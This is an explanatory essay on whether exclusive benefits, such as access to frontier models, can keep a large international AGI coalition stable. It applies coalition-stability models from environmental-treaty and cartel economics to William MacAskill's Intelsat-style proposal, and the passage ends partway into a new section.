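# Can exclusive benefits hold a large international AGI coalition together?

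## What is an AGI coalition, and what makes an agreement between states hold?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. An AGI coalition is a group of states that jointly sponsor and oversee the building of such a system. Several writers have proposed one, but none exists yet. Like every treaty, these proposals face the problem that no higher authority can force a state to join or to stay. A court can take money from a firm that breaks a contract, but it is harder to punish a state. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explained in a chapter on environmental treaties that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but the Court cannot make the offender defend itself, and nobody can make it accept the punishment if it loses. An agreement between states therefore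 lasts only if each member believes that staying serves its own interests better than leaving.

In the economics literature on environmental treaties, coalitions tend to stay small because a more stable climate benefits every country, including those that contributed nothing. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concludes from two different models that such treaties can do little. AGI might be different, because a coalition that owned the most capable AI in the world could, at least in principle, decide who gets to use it. Whether that would hold many states together depends a good deal on what kinds of goods the project produces.

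### Private, public and club goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its supplier can withhold it from those who have not joined or paid. It is rival if one party's use leaves less for others.

A private good, such as a loaf of bread, is both excludable and rival. The frontier AI chips that companies use to train and run large models, such as Nvidia's H100, are also private goods. They are excludable because the seller can refuse to sell them, and rival because a chip installed in a Dutch data centre cannot also be installed in a Brazilian one.

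A public good, such as a street lamp, is available even to people who did not pay for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A published method for testing whether an AI model is dangerous looks similar, since any laboratory can apply it without using it up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that scientists from several regions wrote together, places some risk evaluations and verification methods in this category. They give little competitive edge and serve a common interest, much like the aviation safety work on which Boeing and Airbus cooperate. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, went further in a 2024 statement from Venice, cited in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). The statement's title calls AI safety as a whole a "global public good".

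A club good lies between a private good and a public good. Members share it and outsiders can be kept out, as with a private swimming pool. The AI counterpart is access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's machines. The owner can close an account at any time. Many customers can use the same model, but each request takes computing time, so the good is non-rival (one person's use leaves as much for others) only up to a point, just as a pool can get crowded. If the owner published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone with enough hardware could run a copy, and the club good would become close to a public one.

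### Free-riding and the two stability conditions

Free-riding means enjoying a good that others provide without contributing to it. Suppose two countries share a polluted sea, and each country's cleanup costs it 3 and gives both countries a benefit of 2. If both clean up, each ends with 4 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it ends with −1 and the other with 2. If neither does, both get 0. Whatever its neighbour does, a country is better off by 1 if it doesn't clean up, so neither does, though both would prefer that both did. A fine of 2 for failing to clean up would make cleaning up the better choice, but among states nobody can be relied on to collect it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, gives the same incentive as a reason why collective investment in safety falls short.

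With more than two players, some may cooperate while others free-ride. The standard test of how large the cooperating group will be comes from a paper on price-fixing, *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). It studies an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. The remaining firms sell as much as they like at that higher price. An outsider therefore always earns more than a member, but it does not follow that every cartel must collapse.

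The conclusion is too quick. A member that walks out shrinks the cartel, and the price falls. What it will earn is the profit of an outsider next to a *smaller* cartel, and that may be less than it earns now. Write In(k) for what each member gets when the coalition has k members, and Out(k) for what each outsider gets. The two conditions are then:

- Internal stability: no member gains by leaving, so In(k) ≥ Out(k − 1).
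- External stability: no outsider gains by joining, so Out(k) ≥ In(k + 1).

A coalition that meets both conditions is stable. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel size. They also gave an example in which the only stable size is three, however many more firms the industry has. In that example, n firms face a total demand of n(1 − p) at price p, and making q units costs a firm ½q². Working this through for ten firms gives the following profits, multiplied by 1,000 for legibility.

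| Firms in the cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126.3 | 127.5 |
| 3 | 127.9 | 130.8 |
| 4 | 130.2 | 135.6 |
| 9 | 156.7 | 196.5 |
| 10 | 166.7 | – |

In a cartel of three, a member earns 127.9 and would earn 127.5 if it left, so it stays. An outsider earns 130.8 and would earn 130.2 if it joined, so it stays out. A cartel of four fails because any member can raise its earnings from 130.2 to 130.8 by leaving. All ten firms would earn far more in a cartel of ten, at 166.7 each, but any one of them could then earn 196.5 by leaving.

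Environmental economists applied the same test to states, replacing profits with national benefits. In the FAO's version, a treaty is stable if no signatory wants to withdraw and no other country wants to join.

The test has two limits that matter for AGI. First, it considers one player changing its decision at a time while the others keep theirs, and in its simplest form it treats the players as alike. These assumptions fit poorly when one state brings most of the capability: if the United States left, there might be no project for the others to stay in. Second, economists call agreements that pass the test "self-enforcing", but the test doesn't cover whether members do what they promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call the term a bit misleading because it refers only to the stability of membership. A state could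 remain in an AGI coalition for years while secretly training a rival model.

### What MacAskill proposes

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an unusually concrete plan for an AGI coalition, modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network. He expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the plan as work in progress and does not currently plan to continue this line of research (*The International AGI Project Series*, 2026).

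MacAskill's proposed coalition would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make China more likely to join later. Any other government could buy in as a non-founding member, and so could large companies, though without votes.

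Votes are proportional to equity, meaning ownership shares in the project. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders share 15%, and 10% goes to countries "in good standing" (discussed below). The remaining 23% is for sale in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds threshold.

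Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in a training run). To train a model above it, a member would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. To guard against cheating by the strongest member, every founder would hold a kill switch for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also keep part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically feasible.

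Countries outside the coalition also get a good deal. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably stayed below the training threshold, unless the project gave it permission to exceed it, and has not attacked members, whether by cyberattack or otherwise.

| | Member state | Outsider in good standing | Outsider not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | Share in proportion to investment, plus the outsider's share | Part of the reserved 10% | None |
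| Use of the models | API access | Cheap, restricted API access | None |
| Trade in AI products | Yes | Yes | Cut off |
| Promise not to use AI against its sovereignty | Yes | Yes | None |
| Frontier chips | May buy | No promise | None |
| Influence on decisions | Yes | Unclear | None |

The last row is unclear because MacAskill lists influence as a privilege of members but ties votes to equity, and outsiders in good standing hold some equity. These outsiders would receive a modest income. Half of the reserved tenth is split equally among countries and the other half by population. If about 190 states qualified, a trillion dollars of profit would bring each of them about $260 million, plus $500 million for every 1% of the world's population that lives there.

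These terms raise Out(k), which weakens the reason to join. MacAskill accepts this because he wants outsiders to have less reason to steal the weights or to cut corners on safety in a race against the project. An outsider in good standing is also not quite a free-rider, because although it pays no money, it gives up frontier training, which is arguably the contribution the project most needs from it. Its exclusion cost, meaning what a state loses by being outside the coalition rather than inside it, is mainly the chips, the investor's share of profit and the vote.

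The founders would be comparing membership with a different alternative. MacAskill assumes that without the project the United States would build AGI alone or through its companies, leaving its allies with little control over the result or share in it. An ally that stays out may therefore face an American monopoly. The United States has a more tempting alternative, since it could go alone. MacAskill argues that it should join anyway to share costs, gain foreign talent and secure its supply of chips, and because allies could threaten, for example, to withhold the lithography machines that chip factories need. He concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today.

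A project led by the United Nations would, in his view, be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed something similar, a single facility open to all nations with a legal monopoly on advanced AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines the opposite extreme, in which the US government takes direct control of all AGI development and no other state has to agree to anything.

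Governments have so far signed much looser agreements, and none of the examples below is a plan for states to build AGI together. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with "Super Intelligence" and widen researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026) reported the company's appeal in September. About 400 scientists want an international body to set containment standards and register incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

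### The benefits that advocates claim

Arguments for a joint project often cite five benefits. Each affects the coalition's size only to the extent that members can keep it from outsiders, or outsiders can enjoy it without joining.

The first benefit of membership is access to more capable models. MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, which should put its models well ahead of any competitor's. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), better access to the leading technology is a main attraction for allies of the United States, as it was for the Europeans who joined Intelsat, the satellite consortium.

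Investors would also share the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect controllable systems to create enormous economic value once they can automate a large fraction of the work people now do.

The same authors expect scientific benefits to arrive before financial ones, starting with breakthroughs like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and perhaps new cancer treatments. Because sharing such knowledge with one more country costs little or nothing, they consider it another incentive to join.

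Military advantage is the most speculative of the five. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the first project pulls far ahead of everyone else. Such a project might build an army very rapidly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. How likely this is depends on how fast and how concentrated progress is, and according to the note, nobody knows.

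Finally, Hausenloy and colleagues see safety as the reason to have a consortium at all. Their facility would stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe, and would wait for new evidence. MacAskill's hope is less strict. He argues that a project without close rivals could slow down in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and he thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable".

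## Why do agreements to supply a public good stay small?

Environmental economists derived this result from a simple model in which several states contribute to a public good, such as cuts in emissions. For an AGI coalition, the good could be safety research that everyone can read. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, describe the version below as probably the simplest of its kind.

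### Ten states and one public good

There are N identical states. Each gains b for every unit of the total contribution Q, and contributing q units costs it cq²/2. Its payoff is bQ − cq²/2.

Because cost rises with the square of the contribution, a state that already contributes q faces a cost of about cq for the next unit. A state acting alone ignores the gains to the other N − 1 states and adds units until the cost of the next one equals its own gain, b, which happens at q = b/c. A coalition of n members counts the gain to all of them, nb per unit, so each member contributes nb/c. Outsiders still contribute b/c each, because one more unit is worth b to them whatever the coalition does.

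The total is then (n² − n + N) × b/c. Putting this into the payoff gives the two quantities that the stability test compares, in units of b²/c:

- In(n) = N − n + n²/2
- Out(n) = N − n + n² − ½

With ten states, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Total contributed (in b/c) | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
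| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Full cooperation would give every state 50 instead of 9.5, but a state that left the full coalition would get 81.5. For a coalition of any size, internal stability requires In(n) ≥ Out(n − 1), or

N − n + n²/2 ≥ N − (n − 1) + (n − 1)² − ½.

N cancels, and the rest simplifies to n² − 4n + 3 ≤ 0, or (n − 1)(n − 3) ≤ 0. This holds only when n is between 1 and 3, so at most three states stay. With three members, each gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. Finus and McGinty assume that an indifferent state joins, which makes the stable size three. Other economists assume it stays out and get two.

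A coalition whose only product was published safety research would, on this model, have two or three members. MacAskill's proposal has nine founders.

### What a state gains by leaving

In a coalition of four, each member contributes 4 units at a cost of 8. A member that leaves contributes 1 unit at a cost of ½, so it saves 7.5. But the total falls by 6, because the leaver contributes 3 fewer units and the three remaining members, who now count the gain to only three states, each contribute 1 fewer. The leaver therefore loses 6 in benefits and ends up 1.5 better off.

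A member that leaves a coalition of n saves (n² − 1)/2 and loses 2(n − 1), so the saving grows with the square of n while the loss grows only linearly. In the coalition of ten, the leaver saves 49.5 and loses 18. The model's only punishment for leaving is the other members' reaction, which is too mild to hold a large group together.

The stability condition does not depend on b, c or N. If the good became twice as valuable, every payoff would quadruple, but the coalition would still have three members. It would also have three members in a world of 200 states, so it captures a smaller share of the possible gain when there are more states. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, calculated this share as 12(N − 2)/(N(N − 1)²), which is about 12% for ten states and 0.12% for a hundred.

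Members could make a harsher threat, to end the whole agreement if anyone left. A state leaving the coalition of ten would then get 9.5 instead of 50, so nobody would leave. Some economists assume the agreement would end this way, and in their models the coalition of all states can hold. But once a state has left, the remaining nine get 41.5 each by carrying on and 9.5 each by breaking up. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2019) rejects the threat because carrying it out would not be in the interest of the states that made it.

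Repeating the game raises the same difficulty. Suppose the ten states decide on their contributions every year, and all stop cooperating for good once anyone cheats. A state that cheats gets 90.5 instead of 50 in the first year and 9.5 every year after. It is better off not cheating if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. The FAO derived the same threshold of one half for its own model and noted that it doesn't depend on the number of countries. But once a state has cheated, all ten would gain by forgiving it and starting again, and they all know this in advance. In the second of his two models, Barrett therefore required that an agreement survive renegotiation. With many countries, an agreement could achieve little in that model either.

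### Large treaties that change little

Finus and McGinty credit Barrett with the phrase "paradox of cooperation", meaning that agreements achieve least where cooperation would matter most. The economist Mancur Olson had earlier conjectured that only a small number of countries could sustain full cooperation, and cartel theory had reached similar conclusions about firms. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but that only a small number of countries decide to cooperate. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, reports the same result under many specific assumptions about benefits and damages.

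Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, introduced the name "small coalition paradox" for the finding that coalitions tend to be "either small or shallow". He proposes trade penalties on outsiders as a remedy, but first models what happens without them. In his model, which has the same cost and benefit structure but takes the lower number in a tie, stable groups have two members. Several groups can exist side by side, so ten equal countries form five pairs. A country alone prices carbon at the damage its emissions do to itself, which is a tenth of the damage they do to the world. Each pair counts the damage to both partners, which doubles the price to one fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus concludes that such coalitions perform only slightly better than no cooperation.

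The baseline model explains why coalitions are small but not why some are "shallow", since it predicts three members whatever the stakes. To explain the shallow ones, Karp and Simon use an example from Barrett's later work. Each state can contribute up to one unit. A unit is worth 1 to every state and costs the contributor a fixed amount greater than 1, so nobody contributes alone. A coalition contributes only when it has enough members for their joint benefit from a unit to cover its cost.

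Suppose there are ten states, and each can supply one unit of the good, which costs it 8.5 and is worth 1 to every state. Eight members would not contribute, since 8 is less than 8.5, but nine would. If one of the nine leaves, the others stop contributing and it gets nothing, so it stays and gets 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. The tenth state stays out and gets 9 for free. Nine of the ten states take part, but the world gains only 13.5 out of a possible 15. If a unit costs 2.5 instead, three members are enough, and the world gains 22.5 out of a possible 75. Participation is higher when a unit costs 8.5 because there is so little to gain that none of the nine can leave without ending the agreement.

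The FAO found the same pattern in a model of rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve biological diversity. In this model, the agreement runs indefinitely and has to survive renegotiation. The FAO varied how steeply the conservation cost rises and asked how many rich countries could sustain full cooperation. The benefit parameter is 100 in all the rows below.

| Steepness of cost | Most countries that can fully cooperate | Gain from full cooperation among 20 countries |
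|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 7 | 124.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,823.2 |

When conservation is nearly free, 20 countries acting separately already save 9.98 of the 10 units of diversity that exist, so an agreement would add almost nothing and require almost nothing of its members. When conservation is expensive, they save 3.3 units separately and would save 9.1 together, so an agreement would be valuable, but no more than three countries can sustain one. Carraro and Siniscalco's exception fits this pattern. They found that large stable coalitions exist when countries' environments depend little on one another, which also makes cooperation less useful.

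*A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that the largest number of countries that can sustain cooperation depends on the problem. Three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a "small" number for others. But cooperation among all of the world's roughly 200 countries is self-enforcing only if the gains from cooperating are small.

FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compared the theory with actual treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is hard for the theory to explain because it has many members and demands a lot of them. The FAO's explanation is that the members would have done much of this anyway. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. This is good evidence about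 the United States but weaker evidence about the other members. The treaty also prohibits trade in the banned chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a separate reason to join, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Letting the coalition move first

So far we have assumed that members and outsiders choose their contributions at the same time. Several economists, including Barrett, assume instead that the coalition chooses first, as a market leader might announce its output before its rivals do. Economists call this Stackelberg leadership.

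Letting the coalition move first changes nothing in the baseline model, because outsiders contribute b/c regardless. It matters if each further unit of the public good is worth less than the last, because outsiders then contribute less when the coalition contributes more. A coalition that moves first can hold back so that outsiders contribute more. This makes being an outsider less attractive, so coalitions of more than three can hold, but they become larger partly by contributing less. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* attributes the disappointing results to two effects that almost cancel out. Members contribute more for one another's sake, but they also hold back to shift work onto outsiders.

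Researchers also disagree about how large these coalitions can get. Some of the largest in early calculations required countries to have negative emissions. In 2006, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis kept emissions above zero and found that coalitions had at most four members. Rubio and Ulph, in the same year, found that larger coalitions become stable when emissions fall to the limit of zero. *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, by Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, uses a model in which countries choose their emissions and their clean-up separately. When clean-up is cheap, large coalitions form, even one that includes every country, but each country would clean up anyway. When it is expensive, large coalitions form only if damage is high relative to the benefits of emitting, and they then require negative net emissions, which the paper treats as impossible.

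The limit of three is therefore not robust to the order of moves. The claim that large coalitions add little survives quite well.

### Changing the cost of contributing

Karp and Simon raised a more basic objection, that the existing literature had always assumed the cost of the next unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. They proved that with linear benefits this assumption alone limits a stable coalition to three members, or to two if the rate is strictly increasing. Standard economic theory requires only that each unit cost at least as much as the last. If the cost of the next unit rises quickly at first and then levels off, a stable coalition can be of any size, including all N states.

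Their construction can be applied to the ten states above, with b and c both equal to 1. The cost of the first 9 units stays the same, but after that the cost of each additional unit rises 64 times more slowly. Nine members still contribute 9 units each. When a tenth state joins, a unit is worth 10 to the coalition instead of 9, and the slower rise in cost leads the other nine to increase their contributions to 73 units each. The tenth state also contributes 73. The increase by the other nine is large enough that the tenth state gets 81.5 whether it joins or stays out, so the coalition of ten holds.

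Such curves are plausible. Karp and Simon describe a country that can replace coal power with gas or, at a higher cost, with solar. Switching between technologies produces steps in the cost curve, and a coalition large enough to switch to solar may be stable. They add that its stability is sensitive to the exact numbers. In the ten-state example, a coalition of three is also stable, so states that start with a small coalition could remain stuck there.

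*Stable International Environmental Agreements* makes a more damaging criticism, which applies to coalitions that are large but do not include everyone. If each new member must cause a big jump in everyone's contribution, contributions before the last few jumps must have been tiny. In one of its examples, 23 of 100 countries form a stable coalition, and the arrival of the 23rd multiplies each member's effort by 130, yet each member still does less than one part in 10^65 of what would be best for the world. This figure comes from a specific family of cost curves, and Karp and Simon's kinked curves give milder ones. The problem could be avoided only if the cost curve levelled off and then steepened again at exactly the point the stable coalition reaches, which the paper considers unlikely. The consultancy McKinsey's widely used estimate for greenhouse gases, which the paper cites, does not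 have this shape. Its costs are negative at first, then rise almost in a straight line, and then rise more steeply.

Karp and Simon refuted the idea that coalitions supplying a public good are always limited to three members. They showed that large, effective coalitions are possible, though nobody has shown that they are likely.

### When states are not alike

States differ in their costs and benefits, and economists long believed that this made agreements even smaller. If members maximise their joint payoff and make no payments to one another, some do most of the work while others receive most of the benefit, and those with the worst bargain leave. Finus and McGinty confirmed this for most cases. For example, if states have equal costs but unequal benefits, fewer than three stay, unless three of them are alike.

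They also found an exception. In one example with ten states, two states receive 43% and 41% of the benefit and supply nearly all of the good. Their cost curves are more than a thousand times flatter than the others'. All ten states stay in the agreement without any payments, and their combined payoff is about 1.5 times what it would be with no agreement. They acknowledge that these values are extreme.

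Payments between members (transfers) make cooperation much easier. Suppose one of the ten states receives 70% of the total benefit and the other nine about 3.3% each, while costs are the same for everyone. Under full cooperation, each state still supplies 10 units at a cost of 50. After costs, the big state gains 650 and each small state loses 16.7. A small state that left would gain 29.1, so the big state has to pay each of them at least 45.7 to stay, or about 412 altogether. That leaves the big state with 238, compared with 213.5 if it left. Everyone can therefore be better off inside, and the ten states together gain 500, compared with 75 if they all acted alone.

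Finus and McGinty measure how concentrated the benefits are by the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.5 in this example. With equal costs, a coalition of ten members needs at least 0.47, and one of twenty needs 0.49. Nordhaus puts the same measure for the GDPs of the world's countries at about 0.12, so if a public good benefits countries roughly in proportion to GDP, its benefits are much too evenly spread for this route to work. The result is more relevant to a good that one state values far more than all the others do.

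The payments must also be believable. The 1993 version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper concludes that coalitions can grow by paying new members out of their own gains, potentially until every country has joined, but only with some form of commitment. Nordhaus thinks that transfers make coalitions less stable because they reopen the question of who gets what, a problem he calls the "stab-in-the-back syndrome". Suppose three regions share a surplus of 300 equally and a majority can change the terms. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, but another majority would always prefer some other split.

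Compensating countries for cooperating has worked in a small group. Under the North Pacific fur seal treaty, the United States and Russia, where the seals breed, gave Canada and Japan part of their annual harvest in exchange for an end to hunting at sea. The 1957 version set the amount at 15% of the pelts. The FAO considers the treaty a success, but it had only four parties.

In Finus and McGinty's explanation, inequality helps because members can save by getting units where they cost least, which the baseline model doesn't allow. Before any agreement, the big state in the example contributes 7 units, and its next one would cost it 7. A small state contributes a third of a unit, and its next one would cost it a third. If they join forces, they can get the cheaper units from the small states first, with the big state paying for them. If all states benefited equally, the next unit would already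 cost the same everywhere and there would be no such saving. The stable coalition would again have three members, even with transfers and even if their costs differed. The saving makes membership worthwhile because outsiders get no part of it, although they enjoy the larger total just as members do.

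## How do benefits reserved for members enlarge a coalition?

A coalition of identical states cannot offer its members the kind of saving that held Finus and McGinty's unequal states together, but it could still last if it owned something valuable and gave it only to members.

The theory of such groups comes from the economist James Buchanan, who opened a 1965 article with everyday examples of sharing. European hotels had more shared bathrooms than American ones, and communities on low and middle incomes organised swimming pools where the rich had their own. Buchanan wanted a theory of what lies between private and pure public goods. Each new member of a pool pays part of the cost but adds to the crowding, which Essential Scholars (2023) give as one reason why most clubs limit their membership. (An AGI coalition would have to ask the same question about its computing power.)

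Buchanan's clubs are also voluntary. According to *Retrospectives*, a *Journal of Economic Perspectives* piece on his article, he wanted each person to be able to pay exactly as much for a shared good as they wished. That makes clubs a natural model for states, which nobody can tax.

Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club:

- The members share a resource that works like a public good among them, such as a golf course or the protection of a military alliance.
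- Each member gains from the arrangement, even after paying its dues.
- The club can exclude or penalise non-members at fairly low cost to its members.
- No member wants to leave.

Climate agreements have trouble reserving their main benefit for members, because a country that never joined enjoys the cooler climate just as members do (Dutta and Mateen 2025, *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*). Access to an AI model looks more promising because the owner can close an account. Whether members stay still depends on how much the access is worth compared with the dues.

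### How large must the benefit be?

As an illustration, the baseline model of ten identical states can be extended by giving each coalition member an extra benefit, v, that outsiders do not get. This benefit could represent access to a powerful AI model, and it does not change with the number of members. The extension is not Finus and McGinty's, but it uses their payoffs.

A member now stays if In(n) + v ≥ Out(n − 1). As before, N cancels, and what remains is

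v ≥ (n − 1)(n − 3)/2, in units of b²/c.

With v = 0, this gives the old limit of three states. A benefit of 4 holds five states together, and holding all ten takes 31.5. MacAskill's nine founders would need 24. To help judge whether these benefits are large, the table compares the benefit required with what cooperation is worth to each state, in worlds of different sizes where every state joins.

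| States in the world, all members | Benefit v needed | Each state's gain from the public good, compared with no agreement | v as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 10 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 78% |
| 20 | 161.5 | 180.5 | 89% |
| 100 | 4,801.5 | 4,900.5 | 98% |

The exclusive benefit needed to hold a coalition together grows with roughly the square of its membership, so a coalition of twenty needs a benefit about five times as large as a coalition of ten. In a world with many states, the benefit has to be worth nearly as much to each state as everything it gains from the public good. A small perk, such as a seat on a committee, will not keep a hundred states together.

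In the baseline model, the stable coalition size was three however valuable the public good was. With exclusive benefits, doubling the value of the public good quadruples the benefit needed to keep members from leaving, because members contribute more and so would save more by leaving.

This suggests that a smaller benefit can hold a large coalition together if the coalition asks less of its members. In the model, a coalition of ten demands 10 units from each member because that maximises their joint payoff. Suppose it demands only 5, and that the others keep contributing 5 if somebody leaves. Each member then gets a payoff of 37.5, but would get 45.5 if it left and contributed 1 unit. A benefit worth 8 is therefore enough to keep it in. That is about a quarter of what a coalition demanding 10 units needs, and it would be enough for any number of states. Contributing 5 units each still gives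 every state 28 of the possible 40.5 in gains from cooperation.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus designed his club along these lines. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content. Coalitions in the baseline model choose contributions to suit their current members. In Nordhaus's club, the designers instead set terms that should attract many countries, and each country accepts or rejects them.

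He tested the idea in a model called C-DICE, which divides the world into 15 regions and uses data on output, emissions and trade centred on 2011. Each region weighs the cost of cutting its emissions against its share of the avoided climate damage and its gains or losses from tariffs. A coalition is stable only if no *group* of regions could gain by switching sides, which is a stricter test than the one we have used so far. He ran the model with 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%.

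| Target carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions take part | Regions that join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All, with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | 9 at a 1% tariff, all at about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 at 9%, and not all even at 10% |

Without a tariff, no region joins at any of the four prices. Nordhaus also started the model from the countries that had taken on binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which didn't penalize countries for staying out. In every run, the coalition collapsed and no region cooperated.

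Nordhaus uses the United States to show how the tariff works. If climate damage is $25 per ton and the United States stays out of the club, it emits about 800 million tons more each year and does $16 billion of damage to other countries. Staying out costs it $10 billion a year if every other region is in the club and the tariff is 2%. Across all 15 regions, the damage adds up to $124 billion and the cost of staying out to $102 billion. Even a 2% tariff therefore costs each country roughly as much as its free-riding costs everyone else, although Nordhaus notes that the match is imperfect for individual regions.

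In another example, the United States is deciding whether to join a coalition that already includes the other high-income regions. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff on nonmembers, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff. Of this difference of about $52 billion, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs and $36.7 billion from imposing the tariff on countries still outside. The gain from imposing the tariff shrinks as more countries join and disappears once all have joined. After that, a member's only reason to stay is to avoid being the one country outside.

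At medium tariff rates, a $100 target carbon price leads to a lower world average price than a $50 target, because so many countries prefer to pay the tariff. Nordhaus explains this with the example of a large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage. If damage is $25 per ton, joining means raising its carbon price from $2.50 to $25. If damage is $100 per ton, joining means raising it from $10 to $100, which costs far more, but the tariff does no more harm than before. The ten-state model has the same difficulty, since a more valuable public good calls for a larger exclusive benefit.

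Two later papers extended the model over many periods. In *Climate Club Futures* (Nordhaus, 2021), tariffs and rapid progress in clean technology can together reach ambitious climate goals, but neither is enough alone. Tariffs can't make countries accept very expensive emissions cuts, and cheaper technology doesn't stop them from free-riding. *Dynamic climate clubs* (Nordhaus, 2021), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reaches the same conclusion. In a panel discussion printed as *Steps Toward International Climate Governance* (Nordhaus, Goldberg and Barrett, 2021), Nordhaus estimated that the highest carbon price a club could sustain was between $100 and $200, depending on the tariff. The club becomes more ambitious mainly because technology lowers the cost of membership.

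### Coalitions that harm outsiders

A tariff also makes outsiders worse off, and the harm grows as more countries charge it. In the baseline model, by contrast, each new member of the coalition made outsiders better off. The economist Sang-Seung Yi showed in 1997 that this difference is important. According to Eyckmans and Finus (2009), who summarise the literature that followed, outsiders tend to free-ride when a growing coalition helps them, and stable coalitions are small. If its growth harms them, they tend to join, and stable coalitions are large.

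Price-fixing cartels help outsiders, who can sell at the higher price. Customs unions, whose members drop tariffs on one another and keep a common tariff on everyone else, hurt outsiders. Yi had studied these unions a year earlier and, according to Loke, found that a union grows until it includes every country, provided that any country may join without the existing members' consent. Without that condition, members might turn newcomers away for fear that growth would leave them worse off.

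Research partnerships are closer to an AGI project. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* studies firms that pool their research when some of the results leak to competitors. If a lot leaks, a partnership of the whole industry would be best for society but is rarely stable, because firms can pick up the results without joining. The paper recommends government subsidies for such research, but this remedy isn't available when the free-riders are governments. How much would leak from an AGI project is a separate question, but the project could clearly either help outsiders, for example by publishing safety research, or harm them, for example if a member's companies took over their export markets.

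Harm to outsiders can also leave a coalition with either no members or every state. In a variant of the ten-state example, each member again contributes 5 units, so membership costs a state 8. There is no exclusive benefit, but each member's tariff costs every outsider 2. A state that faces three members loses 6 by staying out, which is less than 8, so it stays out. A state that faces four members loses 8 and might as well join. The next state faces five members and would lose 10, so it joins, and so do all the rest.

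Barrett calls this "tipping". In the panel discussion with Nordhaus, he described work with Astrid Dannenberg on linking climate cooperation to trade. They found that the link can work if a country gains little from free-riding compared with what it would lose in a trade war. Even then, the agreement needs a critical mass of members that have promised to impose tariffs. One, two or three countries may not be enough, and the effort would then collapse. A treaty that takes effect only once enough countries have signed avoids this problem, because no country has to act first. When the benefit is fixed, like v, and the dues are also fixed, there is no such threshold, because a benefit of 8 gives the first state as much reason to join as the tenth.

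### Penalties from outside and benefits from within

A benefit for members and a penalty for outsiders both raise the exclusion cost, so they have the same effect in the stability condition, but they come from different sources.

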